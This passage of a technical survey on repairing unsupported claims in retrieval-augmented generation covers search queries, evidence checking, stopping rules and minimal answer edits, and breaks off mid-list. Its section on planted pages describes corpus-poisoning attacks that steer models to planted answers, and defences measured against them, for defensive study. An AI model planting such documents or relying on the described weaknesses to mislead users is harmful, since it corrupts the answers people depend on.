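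| QuCo-RAG | 41.7 | 35.0 | 59.7 | 48.4 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG beat the best competitor on exact match by 12.0 points with OLMo-2-13B and 8.7 with GPT-5-chat. On word-overlap F1, it gained 13.2 points with OLMo-2-13B but only 3.2 with GPT-5-chat (73.3 against 70.1). Some of GPT-5-chat's extra exact matches may therefore come from wording closer to the reference rather than from more correct answers.

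These scores do not show how much the cleaner queries contributed, because QuCo-RAG differs from the other systems both in when it searches and in what it searches for. No experiment changed only the query. Two tests each removed a trigger together with its query, so they do not separate the two effects either. With OLMo-2-7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match fell from 32.7 to 30.2 without the search before generation, and to 27.6 without the checks during generation.

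Results on rare names hint that the queries matter. On 180 questions whose names never occurred in the training corpus, OLMo-2-7B scored 12.8 without retrieval, 11.1 with FLARE, 12.2 with DRAGIN and 22.8 with QuCo-RAG. FLARE and DRAGIN each ran about one search per question, but neither scored higher than the model without retrieval. Contaminated queries would explain this, since a model that has never seen a name is likely to invent the details that go with it. Min and colleagues instead attribute it to the trigger, arguing that models can't recognise their own uncertainty about rare names, though both explanations could be true.

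### When the model's guess helps

Leaving out the doubtful name makes the search less effective when the guess was right. For example, searching for "Priya Raman Osmund" would probably find her page more easily than searching for "Osmund Holdings chief executive".

In query expansion, a model writes a short passage that might answer the question, and the system combines it with the query. For keyword search, Query2doc joins the passage to several copies of the original query. HyDE averages the embeddings of the passage and the query. Both methods rely on the invented passage resembling a real passage that answers the question, even if its facts are wrong.

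Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested that assumption on fact-checking datasets. They split the claims by whether the model's passage contained a sentence that the real evidence entailed. The table shows how much of the needed evidence was in the top five results on FEVER when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages.

| Search method | Without expansion | With expansion, all claims | Passage contained a true fact from the evidence | Passage contained none |
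|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with Query2doc | 31.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 23.8% |
| Embeddings with HyDE | 26.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 23.4% |

Expansion helped on average because GPT-4o-mini already knew relevant facts for most FEVER claims. The figures do not prove that it made results worse for the rest. The scores without expansion cover all claims, and claims the model knew nothing about may be harder to search for with any query. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) also link the success of expansion to what the model knows.

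A flagged name is some evidence that the model didn't know the fact, so query expansion is a poor basis for repair. The system should first search with the neutral query, which omits the name. If that search finds nothing, the system can reasonably try one that includes the name, but it should keep the name only if a new passage supports it.

### Copying names from the question and the answer

*Re:CAP* builds its new queries around names it copies from the question and answer. Each round produces five queries, and any query built around a name must contain that exact name. This stops the model from replacing "Osmund Holdings" with "the parent company". *Re:CAP* also loosens some queries by dropping a condition from the original question, such as a date. It gives the model earlier queries that found nothing new as examples to avoid.

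Most of the improvement came from the anchors. Without them, the share of needed documents that the system found fell by 8.6 percentage points on MuSiQue and 4.2 on HotpotQA. Removing them raised the share by 1.5 points on MultiHop-RAG, whose questions about news articles usually name the relevant entities already. Repeated runs on MuSiQue varied by about 0.4 points.

But exact copying also preserves wrong names. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of an actor who starred in *The Monster* and also appeared in *The Savages*. The actor is Zoe Kazan, but the first answer named Toma Caragiu, a real Romanian actor who appeared in neither film, and the sampled queries asked about Caragiu's country, citizenship and birthplace. The system examined 137 documents and found neither of the two it needed, whereas an ordinary search returning the same number found one.

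In another case, the search succeeded after the model used a name from memory. The question asked for the nationality of the director of a 2008 film based on a novel by Jeanne DuPrau. The first search found neither the film nor the director, and the model said so in its answer. It then wrote queries about *City of Ember* and its director, Gil Kenan, which led to his biography. A plain keyword search had not returned that page in its top 500 results.

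The paper proposes checking anchors against the retrieved documents first and making an anchor optional when the match is weak. For the question about *The Monster*, that would probably have shifted the queries towards the film titles. This approach seems better than banning unsupported names, because it leaves room for a correct guess like *City of Ember*. The researchers also reran 33 questions on which earlier versions had done worse than plain search. The default version fixed 22, and most of the remaining failures involved an invented anchor.

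Re:CAP makes 250 to 500 model calls per question and costs $0.59 to $2.05 each time, so it is too slow and expensive to run on every live answer and is meant for periodic audits. Its scores measure documents found rather than answers corrected. But the anchoring rule takes almost no computation, so a repair system could use it without the rest of Re:CAP.

### Sub-questions that lose their entity

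A query can also fail because it omits a name it needs. Many systems split a multi-hop question into smaller ones before searching, when they don't yet know the bridge entity. *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the hometown of the author who wrote a novel about a male roe deer. The second sub-question asks for the home city of "this author". Searching with those words returned a passage about J. K. Rowling, who was born in Yate, and the system answered "Yate".

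In a sample of 300 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets, the top two results contained on average 18.29% less of the needed evidence for the second sub-question than for the first.

The ChainRAG system answers the sub-questions in order. When a sub-question contains a word such as "this" or "it", a language model rewrites the question using the earlier questions and answers. The search for the author's home city then becomes "What was the home city of Felix Salten?", which leads to Vienna. If the previous sub-question has no answer, the system can't fill in the name, so it passes along a summary of the text it found.

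With GPT-4o-mini on 200 MuSiQue questions, standard RAG scored 19.0 on exact match, standard RAG with sub-questions scored 26.0, and ChainRAG scored 37.0 or 38.5, depending on how it combined the results. ChainRAG also links sentences that share names and searches along those links, so rewriting accounts for only part of the gain.

Filling in names can pass errors from one search to the next. If the first sub-answer is wrong, ChainRAG writes the wrong name into the next query. In one version, Zhu and colleagues reduce the damage by basing the final answer on all the retrieved sentences rather than on the sub-answers, but by then the later searches have already used the wrong name. Checking whether the retrieved evidence supports each sub-answer before rewriting the next query would address the problem earlier.

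Lee and Lim (2026), in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*, cite an average accuracy of 79.3% for ChainRAG's recovery of missing names. Their system, Dual Entity Recovery RAG, avoids the rewrite by waiting for each answer before it writes the next sub-question, which it is instructed to write with the name included. When a question compares two named things, the system writes all the sub-questions at once because no name is missing.

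They compared three ways of writing sub-questions on the same basic RAG system with GPT-4o-mini. The scores are F1.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all sub-questions in advance | 39.4 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| Fill in missing names afterwards, as in ChainRAG | 45.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| Write each sub-question after the previous answer | 49.9 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

This comparison is better evidence about query writing than QuCo-RAG's scores, because the rest of the system stayed the same. Writing the name into the query from the start helped on the two datasets with more varied or longer chains. On HotpotQA, where most questions have two hops, it did slightly worse than the alternatives. Each test used only 200 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

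A name can also disappear after a successful search. Systems often return single sentences, and "He won the Academy Award for Best Actor" could refer to either Daniel Day-Lewis or Tom Hanks. Lee and Lim put the main subject of the source passage in front of each sentence before giving it to the model. To isolate this step, they gave the model the same passages in different forms. Splitting the passages into sentences lowered F1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points, and adding the subjects raised it by 1.6 to 3.2. Exact match changed less consistently, falling by half a point on MuSiQue.

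In a repair system, labeling each passage with a single subject could prevent some wrong-subject errors when the model reads new evidence, but it could also cause them when a passage includes sentences about someone else.

### Rephrasing the query or fetching more results

When a clean query fails, a system can reword it or take more results from the same search. *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) bases the choice on novelty, which is 1 minus the similarity between the new passages and those the system already has. If another search still looks worthwhile but novelty is below 0.20, the system rewrites the query, since repeating it would mostly return the same text. For "Osmund Holdings chief executive", it might try "Osmund Holdings CEO" or "who leads Osmund Holdings".

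When the evidence looks contradictory or unreliable, Pu's system removes the bad passages before it rewrites the query and searches again. This order helps repair because a discarded passage about the wrong Martin Hale cannot influence the new query.

*Doctor-RAG* fetches more candidates when the query was sound but the retriever missed the relevant document. When faulty reasoning produced a bad query, it keeps the steps before the mistake and redoes the reasoning and searches that followed. Fetching more results for the query "Igor Maslennikov mother" is unlikely to help, since most of them would be about the wrong man.

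Even when the original query is sound, rewording it may find more of the needed documents than taking more results from it. On MuSiQue, *Re:CAP* found 90.1% of the needed documents after examining an average of 238 per question. The same combination of keyword and embedding search found 77.2% in the top 500 results for the original question, and a stronger commercial embedding model found 85.4% in its top 500. Reranking can move a useful page up the list, but it can't add one the search missed.

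### Entities that stay hard to retrieve

Some pages are hard to find with any reasonable query. In embedding search, each passage has a fixed position, so a passage far from the queries that should find it will rank low. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) calls entities with such pages blind spots and measures them with a retrieval probability score (RPS).

To compute the score for an entity, they take the things linked to it in Wikidata and use each one's opening Wikipedia paragraph as a query. They then rank the entity's own paragraph among 799 paragraphs about things unrelated to the query. The score is

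RPS = queries that rank the entity in the top 50 / all queries for that entity

If Priya Raman had ten linked entities, including Osmund, and her page reached the top 50 for two of them, her RPS would be 0.2. Random ranking would give 50/800, or about 0.06. Contriever, an older embedding model, averaged only about 0.11.

A small model could predict the score from the entity's embedding alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 across eight retrievers. The problem therefore comes partly from the entity's position in the embedding space, which rewording a query does not change.

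The researchers' remedy, ARGUS, changes the index before anyone asks a question. It extracts the names in each document and flags those with a predicted RPS below 0.3. For each flagged name, it looks up two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, adds each to a separate copy of the document, and indexes the copies alongside the original. For example, a passage that mentions a little-known company might gain a copy that also explains what the company does. In another version, a language model adds short explanations to a single copy.

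Across the eight retrievers and three benchmarks, adding the paragraphs raised nDCG@5 by 3.4 points and nDCG@10 by 4.5. These scores, out of 100, are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first five or ten results. The average gain over the two measures was 6.8 points on ImpliRet, 3.4 on BRIGHT and 1.7 on RAR-b. The experiments did not test whether the retrieved text corrected any answers.

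The evidence for choosing names by their RPS is weaker. With the retriever BGE-M3, the score on three BRIGHT subjects was 10.4 originally, 11.5 with descriptions for randomly chosen names, 12.6 with descriptions for every name and 13.9 with descriptions only for flagged names. But ARGUS flagged 95% of the names in BRIGHT for this retriever, so skipping the other 5% seems unlikely to explain the difference between 12.6 and 13.9. In another comparison in the paper, describing every name scored 13.3. Describing every name may work nearly as well as describing only flagged ones, though it would make the index larger for retrievers with fewer blind spots.

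ARGUS also needs a source of descriptions. Wikipedia won't cover most of a company's clients, parts or internal projects, so the company would have to supply its own descriptions. Keyword search is worth trying first, because it can match a rare name exactly, regardless of the name's embedding. In Min and colleagues' tests with OLMo-2-7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG scored 32.7 with BM25 keyword search. It scored lower with both embedding retrievers tested, and the weaker one gave 27.5.

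## Judging what the second search brings back, and when to stop

Suppose the query "Osmund Holdings chief executive" returns these five passages.

| Passage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Osmund's website: "The group's chief executive since 2021 is Priya Raman." | Accept | It answers the question about the right company |
| Trade magazine: "Martin Hale, chief executive of Osmund Dairies, opened the plant." | Reject | It is about a different company |
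| Newspaper, 2022: "Osmund Holdings' chief executive welcomed the results." | Insufficient | It names nobody |
| Newspaper, 2018: "Peter Lund, chief executive of Osmund Holdings, has resigned." | Reject | It names a former holder of the post |
| Unsigned web page: "Martin Hale runs Osmund Holdings." | Reject unless confirmed | Its source is unknown, and it conflicts with the company's website |

Hale's name is in two of these passages and Raman's is in one, so a system that counted matches would keep the wrong name. A new passage should change the answer only if it is about the right entity, states the missing fact, fits with the other evidence and comes from a trustworthy source.

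### Namesakes and real conflicts

*Select, Don't Train* (2026) gives a prompt for deciding which Wikipedia entry a name refers to. The prompt tells the model to compare each candidate with the role, field and attributes in the surrounding text, ignore candidates that merely share the name, and answer "None of the candidates" if none clearly fits. A repair system needs that last option because a search for an obscure person may return only better-known namesakes. The system should also take the person's role from the question and the earlier passages, not from the sentence it is checking.

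When two people share a name, true statements about them can look contradictory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor, and a third falsely gives 1998. A system that returns only one year omits a correct answer, but returning all three would repeat the false one.

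Their method assigns each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debate their answers over several rounds, and an aggregator combines the answers that remain. This raised accuracy by up to 11.4 points on a dataset of ambiguous names and by up to 15.8 points on one with misinformation. Cases that combine ambiguous names with misinformation remain hard. On the researchers' own dataset, which mixes namesakes, false documents and irrelevant ones, the best ordinary RAG system reached an exact-match score of only 32.6.

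A simpler precaution is to attach the full subject and date to each candidate answer before comparing them. Lund's resignation in 2018 is then consistent with Raman's appointment in 2021, while the answers naming Hale and Raman still conflict.

### Why scoring passages one at a time fails

Many systems score each passage separately on whether it states the needed fact, then drop those with low scores. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) shows that this works badly when an answer depends on several passages.

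Kumar turned each question into a statement with the answer left vague, so "Who directed Inception?" became "a person directed Inception". An entailment model then estimated whether each paragraph implied the statement. In a second version, the statement contained the correct answer, which a real system would not have. The table shows the AUROC for separating the paragraphs needed to answer the question from the others.

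| Dataset | Answer left vague | Correct answer filled in |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (multi-hop) | 0.523 | 0.614 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 0.560 | 0.632 |
| SQuAD (single-hop) | 0.927 | 0.951 |

One HotpotQA question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A paragraph about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a paragraph about Temple names the government position she held. Neither paragraph alone supports the full answer, so a filter that requires a single paragraph to support it can reject both.

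Scoring the two needed paragraphs together raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.664 to 0.881. The extra length doesn't explain the gain. A needed paragraph joined to an irrelevant one was longer than the needed pair, but its average entailment probability was 0.127, compared with 0.540 for the pair.

The filter also made answers worse. With Qwen2.5-1.5B writing the answers, it lowered exact match by 13.4 points on HotpotQA, 6.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 11.2 on MuSiQue, compared with keeping all five retrieved paragraphs. The filter had discarded more than half of the needed paragraphs. The abstract reports significant harm in every test, but with the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), all the selection methods performed about equally badly.

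No other automatic selection method significantly beat keeping all five paragraphs, but supplying exactly the right paragraphs did, by 8.0 to 20.1 points. A repair system should therefore keep passages that contain only part of the evidence, because a later search may find the rest.

#### Using the sub-question

Scoring works much better when the system tests each passage against the step it is meant to answer. In the film question, the second step is "What government position did Shirley Temple hold?" On MuSiQue, testing passages this way raised the AUROC for finding the paragraph needed for a later step from 0.546 to 0.840.

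That result used sub-questions from the dataset, with the earlier answers already filled in. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-question from the original question and the top retrieved paragraph, AUROC was only 0.637. When that paragraph was the wrong one, AUROC was 0.546, no better than with the original question. Kumar did not test whether the better scores lead to better answers.

A repair system has already written a sub-question for its search, so it can reuse that sub-question to judge the passages it retrieves. If the earlier hop is wrong, a passage about the wrong company will pass the test.

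### Judging the passages as a set

Once the system has evidence for each hop, it needs to decide whether everything together supports the answer. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, make that decision in three steps:

1. A small model estimates the probability that each passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither.
2. The program summarises these estimates across all the passages. The summary includes the strongest support, the strongest refutation, how far the passages disagree and how uncertain the retrieval was.
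3. A simple classifier labels the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported.

The last label covers missing hops and conflicts that the evidence does not resolve. The system then computes

score = P(supported) − β × uncertainty

and answers only if the label is "supported" and the score is above a threshold. The weight β controls how heavily uncertainty counts against answering.

Simpler ways of combining the estimates lose information. Taking the highest support score can approve an answer with a missing hop, while averaging can hide one clear refutation among several irrelevant passages. On a test set built from HotpotQA, SURE-RAG scored an F1 of 0.895, averaged over the three labels, compared with 0.652 for averaging the estimates and 0.728 for GPT-4o as judge. But a model that read all the passages at once scored 0.889, so the main benefit may come from considering the passages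 together, however the system does it.

The table shows the share of answers that lacked sufficient support when each system answered only the questions it scored highest.

| Share of questions answered | Averaging | SURE-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.9% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 36.0% |
| 70% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

The test set probably explains why the advantage disappears. The published figures imply that only about a third of its examples had sufficient evidence, so even a perfect system that answered 70% of all the examples would give unsupported answers in about half of the cases it answered.

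SURE-RAG also transferred poorly to HaluBench, a set of more natural answers, where its F1 for finding unsafe answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues conclude that judging sufficiency and detecting hallucinations are separate problems. The result could also mean that SURE-RAG learned patterns specific to its short, artificially altered training examples. For longer answers, a general model that reads all the passages together seems the safer starting point.

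### Planted pages and false support

A passage can state the missing fact clearly and still be false. Someone may have planted it, or a language model may have written it and repeated another model's mistake. In both cases, a verifier that finds the doubtful name in the passage will correctly conclude that the passage supports the name. Contaminated queries increase this risk because they search for the doubtful name directly.

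Researchers call the deliberate version corpus poisoning. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, tested a defence that also relies on a second search. It works as follows:

1. Remove retrieved documents that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question.
2. Write a candidate answer from each remaining document separately.
3. Search again for each candidate, leaving out the documents that produced the candidates.
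4. Have the model filter the new evidence and combine it with what it remembers from training.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with up to five planted documents for each question. Astute RAG and TrustRAG are earlier defences that compare the retrieved documents with the model's own knowledge. TrustRAG also looks for groups of suspiciously similar documents.

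| System | Correct, nothing planted | Correct, five planted | Gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79% | 30% | 64% |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 64% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 68% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 77% | 5% |

Leaving the first search's documents out of the second search matters most for repair. When Wei and colleagues let the second search return them, the system gave the planted answer 19% of the time instead of 5%. A page that introduced a doubtful name should therefore not count as evidence for it.

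ShieldRAG puts candidate names into its queries, which a repair system should normally avoid. This may work because it also searches for the rival candidates. When it searched for only one candidate, it gave the planted answer 22% of the time.

These results probably overstate how well the defence would protect a private collection. Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the same questions correctly with no documents at all, more than ShieldRAG did under attack. Removing the step that draws on the model's memory raised the planted-answer rate from 5% to 14%, and a model has no such memory of a company's internal records. In a separate test on HotpotQA, the planted-answer rate rose from 20% to 27% when the attacker knew the defence's filter settings.

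Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence can backfire. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), adding this instruction raised the share of answers that endorsed a planted claim from 35% to 61%, with one planted passage per HotpotQA question. TrustRAG cut the share to 11%. A detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 cases with one planted passage but none with five, when most of the retrieved text was false.

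Dahal and Xiong also found that simple name matching can make a defence look less effective than it is. They reviewed 20 answers in which TrustRAG appeared to have introduced the planted claim, and 14 of them mentioned the claim only to question or reject it.

Other defences had lower attack success rates in narrower tests. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) reports that, for one retriever at the strongest attack setting, attacks succeeded 90% of the time without a defence and at most 2% of the time with one. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) removes one document at a time and measures how much the answer changes. Combined with a retriever trained to rank false documents lower, this reduced measured attack success to zero on Natural Questions. The removal test might suit repair less well, because removing the only page that names Osmund's chief executive would also change the answer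 sharply.

A system can also give more weight to trusted sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance score by a reliability weight for its type of source. With invented weights of 0.9 for a company filing and 0.3 for an anonymous page, a filing with a relevance of 0.6 scores 0.54 and outranks an anonymous page with a relevance of 0.9, which scores 0.27. The study tested this only where the type of source identified the unreliable documents. The weight should depend on where the system obtained the page, because an attacker can put a recent date or a claim of official endorsement in the text.

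For an important fact, it makes sense to require either an authoritative source or two independent ones.

### When to stop searching

Each extra search may find the missing fact, but it also gives the verifier another chance to accept something false. Suppose the fact is not in the collection and the verifier wrongly accepts something in 5% of searches. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false acceptance is about 10% after two searches and 30% after seven (1 − 0.95^7).

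In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at declining unanswerable ones.

#### HALT

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed cap. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) instead stops when the evidence covers every step of the question. It first lists the claims the evidence must establish. After each search, a verifier compares the new sentences with each claim and labels them as a match, partial match or no match. The search ends once every claim has a match.

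They tested this on 1,000 questions from each dataset, using a search agent built on Qwen2.5-3B with at most eight rounds. The needed evidence was always in the small pool of paragraphs supplied with the question. For the results in the table, the model wrote HALT's claims from the question alone, as it would in real use. Each cell gives exact match, then the average number of rounds.

| Stopping rule | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
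|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's normal run | 18.2; 5.52 | 30.6; 5.71 | 7.6; 5.52 |
| Cap of three rounds | 18.4; 3.00 | 29.4; 3.00 | 6.6; 3.00 |
| Cap of five rounds | 18.7; 5.00 | 30.9; 5.00 | 7.6; 5.00 |
| HALT | 18.5; 4.56 | 30.5; 4.69 | 7.5; 5.40 |

HALT and a cap of five rounds both reduced the number of searches with almost no loss of accuracy. Compared with the cap, HALT saved less than half a round on two datasets and used more rounds on MuSiQue.

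Savings were larger, at 20% to 45%, when the claims came from the datasets' own annotations. With these claims, HALT stopped the search on 67.6% of HotpotQA questions, and exact match fell by 0.9 points. When the agent had to search all of Wikipedia instead of the small pool, HALT stopped the search on only 6.4% of questions. In a second Wikipedia test, on the multi-hop dataset Bamboogle, HALT used claims the model had written and stopped the search on 2.4% of questions. Exact match did not change in either Wikipedia test.

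The verifier sometimes stopped for the wrong reason. When Roh and Han gave it claims from a different question, it still marked them all as covered for 19.6% of HotpotQA questions.

The same check was more useful for finding searches that had ended too early. An agent built on the larger Qwen2.5-7B usually stopped by itself, often before the evidence covered every claim. When the check used claims the model had written, making the agent continue in those cases raised exact match across all questions by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.6 on MuSiQue.

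Repair usually involves one missing fact, so it is sensible to stop as soon as a passage passes the acceptance test. If none passes, a sensible limit is two or three differently worded searches. None of these studies tested a limit for repair, so that number is only a starting point.

### When no passage passes

If the searches fail, the system should not present the doubtful name as fact. It can write "The retrieved documents do not name Osmund's chief executive" and keep the supported parts of the answer. It should not write that Osmund has no chief executive, because a failed search does not show that. Saving the failed queries lets a person check later whether the page is missing or just hard to find.

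Models often answer questions they should decline. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned the future, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%.

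The researchers classified retrieved documents by whether they seemed to support an answer or suggested that none existed. The six models tested declined to answer only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% when all of them suggested that none existed. A repair system should therefore remove passages about namesakes and passages from untrustworthy sources before the model writes the final text, while keeping passages that are merely incomplete.

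Instructions can make models decline more often, at some cost in correct answers. The table gives averages for six models with search.

| Instruction | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Declining is allowed | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Judge first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |

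The examples lowered scores on answerable questions by 1.8 points and raised them on unanswerable ones by 13.2. If success on each kind of question counts equally, the examples help overall when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable (1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 13.2)). The drop on answerable questions varied by model, though. Telling Llama-3.3-70B that it could decline lowered its accuracy on them by 5.5 points.

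Stricter rules lose more correct answers. In Roh and Han's test on all of Wikipedia, exact match was 39.1% on the questions where HALT found full coverage and 9.2% on the rest. HALT only controls when the search ends, so the agent answered both groups. A system that answered only the first group would be right far more often when it did answer, but it would lose about three-quarters of its correct answers. That loss might be acceptable for drug doses, but probably not for general search.

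## Changing only the affected part of the answer

The system can edit the answer once it has found a passage that settles the missing fact or has given up searching. Suppose the answer contains "Martin Hale has run the Osmund Group since 2021", and the new search finds the sentence "The group's chief executive since 2021 is Priya Raman." The system could make any of four edits.

| Edit | Result | Main risk |
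|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | Nothing remains | The answer no longer covers part of the question |
| Replace it with source text | "The group's chief executive since 2021 is Priya Raman." | The sentence may rely on its old surroundings, as "the group" does |
| Rewrite it | "Priya Raman became the Osmund Group's chief executive in 2021." | The model may introduce a new error |
| Swap the name alone | "Priya Raman has run the Osmund Group since 2021." | The rest of the sentence may have been true only of the old name |

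Swapping the name changes the least text and doesn't need a language model. But if the answer had said "since 2015", the swap would have put Raman in charge six years too early, so the system should check the whole sentence again. Replacing "Colin Ashby" with "Edith Farrow" can also leave a "he" in the next sentence that should now be "she", or a citation that still points to the old passage. A program that makes several swaps by position should start at the end of the answer, because a longer or shorter name shifts all the text after it.

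If the search fails, the system may be able to cut the claim down to the part that has support instead of deleting all of it.

### Deletion, source text and rewriting compared

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three sets of edits on the 916 RAGTruth answers that their detector had flagged. A rule-based program split the answers into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, gave 3,014 of them a support probability below 0.50, and these went to repair. Each set of edits adds one option to the set before it:

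- **Removal-only** deletes every claim sent to repair.
- **Extractive** first tries to replace the claim with the source fragment that shares the most words with it, and deletes the claim if that fails.
- **Generative** first asks a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to rewrite the claim. If that fails, it tries a source fragment, then deletion.

A replacement or rewrite must pass a "do-no-harm gate", which rejects text containing a name, date or number that is not in the source. The verifier then checks the edited text again.

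One of their examples is the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the possible prison term but not the arrest date, and the verifier gave the whole claim a support probability of 0.00. Removal-only deleted the claim, including the supported prison term. The extractive version replaced it with "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", copied from the source. The generative version wrote "She could face 15 years in prison." The number 15 is in the source, so the gate had no basis for rejecting either replacement.

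The table shows the edits each version made and the percentage-point drop in the share of answers that three judge models labelled as containing unsupported content.

| | Removal-only | Extractive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
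| Fall according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Fall according to Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Fall according to Gemma-2-27B | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

Deletion reduced judged hallucination the most but kept the least text, while the generative version reduced it the least and kept the most. The judges agreed on that order but disagreed widely about the size of the effect. The Qwen figures may also overstate the improvement, because the same model had decided which claims to repair and which edits to accept.

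The generative version still deleted more than half of the claims sent to repair, even after trying to use source text in place of a rewrite. The rewriter proposed new text for 1,686 of the 3,014 claims, and 913 of those rewrites were accepted. The results therefore describe rewriting with a strict gate and two fallbacks, and a system that accepted every rewrite could behave quite differently.

Deletion also has a built-in advantage on this measure, since an empty answer contains no unsupported claims. It also removes sound text, because most of the verifier's flags were false alarms. On the 176 answers that annotators had marked as clean, the removal-only version kept 74.6% of the text and the generative version kept 90.0%. Rewriting does less damage after a false alarm because it usually keeps some of the sound content.

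The amount of text kept is a poor measure of the text's quality. In one restaurant description, the verifier rejected the claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." The extractive version replaced it with "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The source supports the new sentence, but the description has lost its remark about ambience and gained an unrelated complaint. The study's retention measure counts this as content kept. The generative version shortened the claim to "The ambiance is classy and casual."

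Rewriting also worked well on a set of computer instructions. The answer included a step to scroll to the "Default browser" section, which is named "Web browser" in the source. The generative version changed little besides the section name, and the instruction stayed readable. The extractive version copied the source's whole sentence, including the label "Step 4".

All of these repairs used the original source, with no new search. The study measured whether the source supported the repaired answers, not whether they were correct or useful. Its pipeline could have replaced Ashby with Farrow, whose name is in passage A, but it could not have found Raman.

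If a system does search again, it has to add the new passages to the text the gate checks against. Otherwise, the gate will reject "Priya Raman" as a name absent from the source. Even with the new passages added, only the second run of the verifier can catch a wrong relation, such as calling Ashby the founder, and it may repeat any mistake from the first run.

### Revising answers with low support scores

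Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, measured correctness, using questions with known answers. Their system also works with passages it already has. It uses GPT-4o mini for every step:

1. Turn the passages into a list of short, self-contained facts that bear on the question.
2. Draft an answer and a brief rationale from that list.
3. Score from 0 to 1 how well the listed facts support the draft.
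4. Keep the draft if the score reaches a fixed threshold, and revise it otherwise.

For the question about Tarnbrook's founder, the list should include "Edith Farrow founded Tarnbrook" and "Colin Ashby was Tarnbrook's first engineer". A draft that names Ashby as founder should then get a low score, and the revision should name Farrow. The system saves the facts, draft, rationale, score and final answer, so a person can see which step went wrong.

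However, the score compares the draft with the list rather than with the passages. If the first step wrongly listed Ashby as the founder, a draft naming him would score well. A safer version would require an exact quotation for each fact.

The table shows accuracy on 1,000 questions from each dataset. PubMedQA contains biomedical questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", and SQuAD's answers are short phrases.

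| Version | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71.2% | 62.4% |
| Listed facts with importance weights | 69.8% | 47.7% |
| Support score against the raw passages | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| Full PAVE | 73.3% | 95.1% |

The PubMedQA gain over ordinary RAG is 21 questions in 1,000, which could be chance. The SQuAD gain is far too large to be chance, and accuracy was still 92.8% on a larger set of 5,000 questions. But it is hard to tell how much of the SQuAD gain came from revising unsupported drafts, because none of the four versions used a plain list of facts without weights or scores. The list alone might account for much of the improvement.

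Shorter answers may also explain part of PAVE's improvement. On 100 SQuAD questions, PAVE corrected 23 of the 25 mistakes made by the version that scored drafts against raw passages, and made one new mistake. The median answer shrank from 71 words to 2. The scoring accepted correct answers with different wording, so brevity alone shouldn't have earned credit, but a two-word answer has much less room for a wrong statement.

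PAVE's revision step can replace the whole answer, which makes sense when the answer is two words long. For an answer of several sentences, the procedure would have to run on one claim at a time to avoid changing the sound ones.

### RARR: searching, then changing as little as possible

The model for combining a new search with a small edit is several years old. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that takes text from any language model, looks for evidence on the web and corrects the text where the evidence disagrees. It works as follows:

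1. A model writes questions that cover every point in the text.
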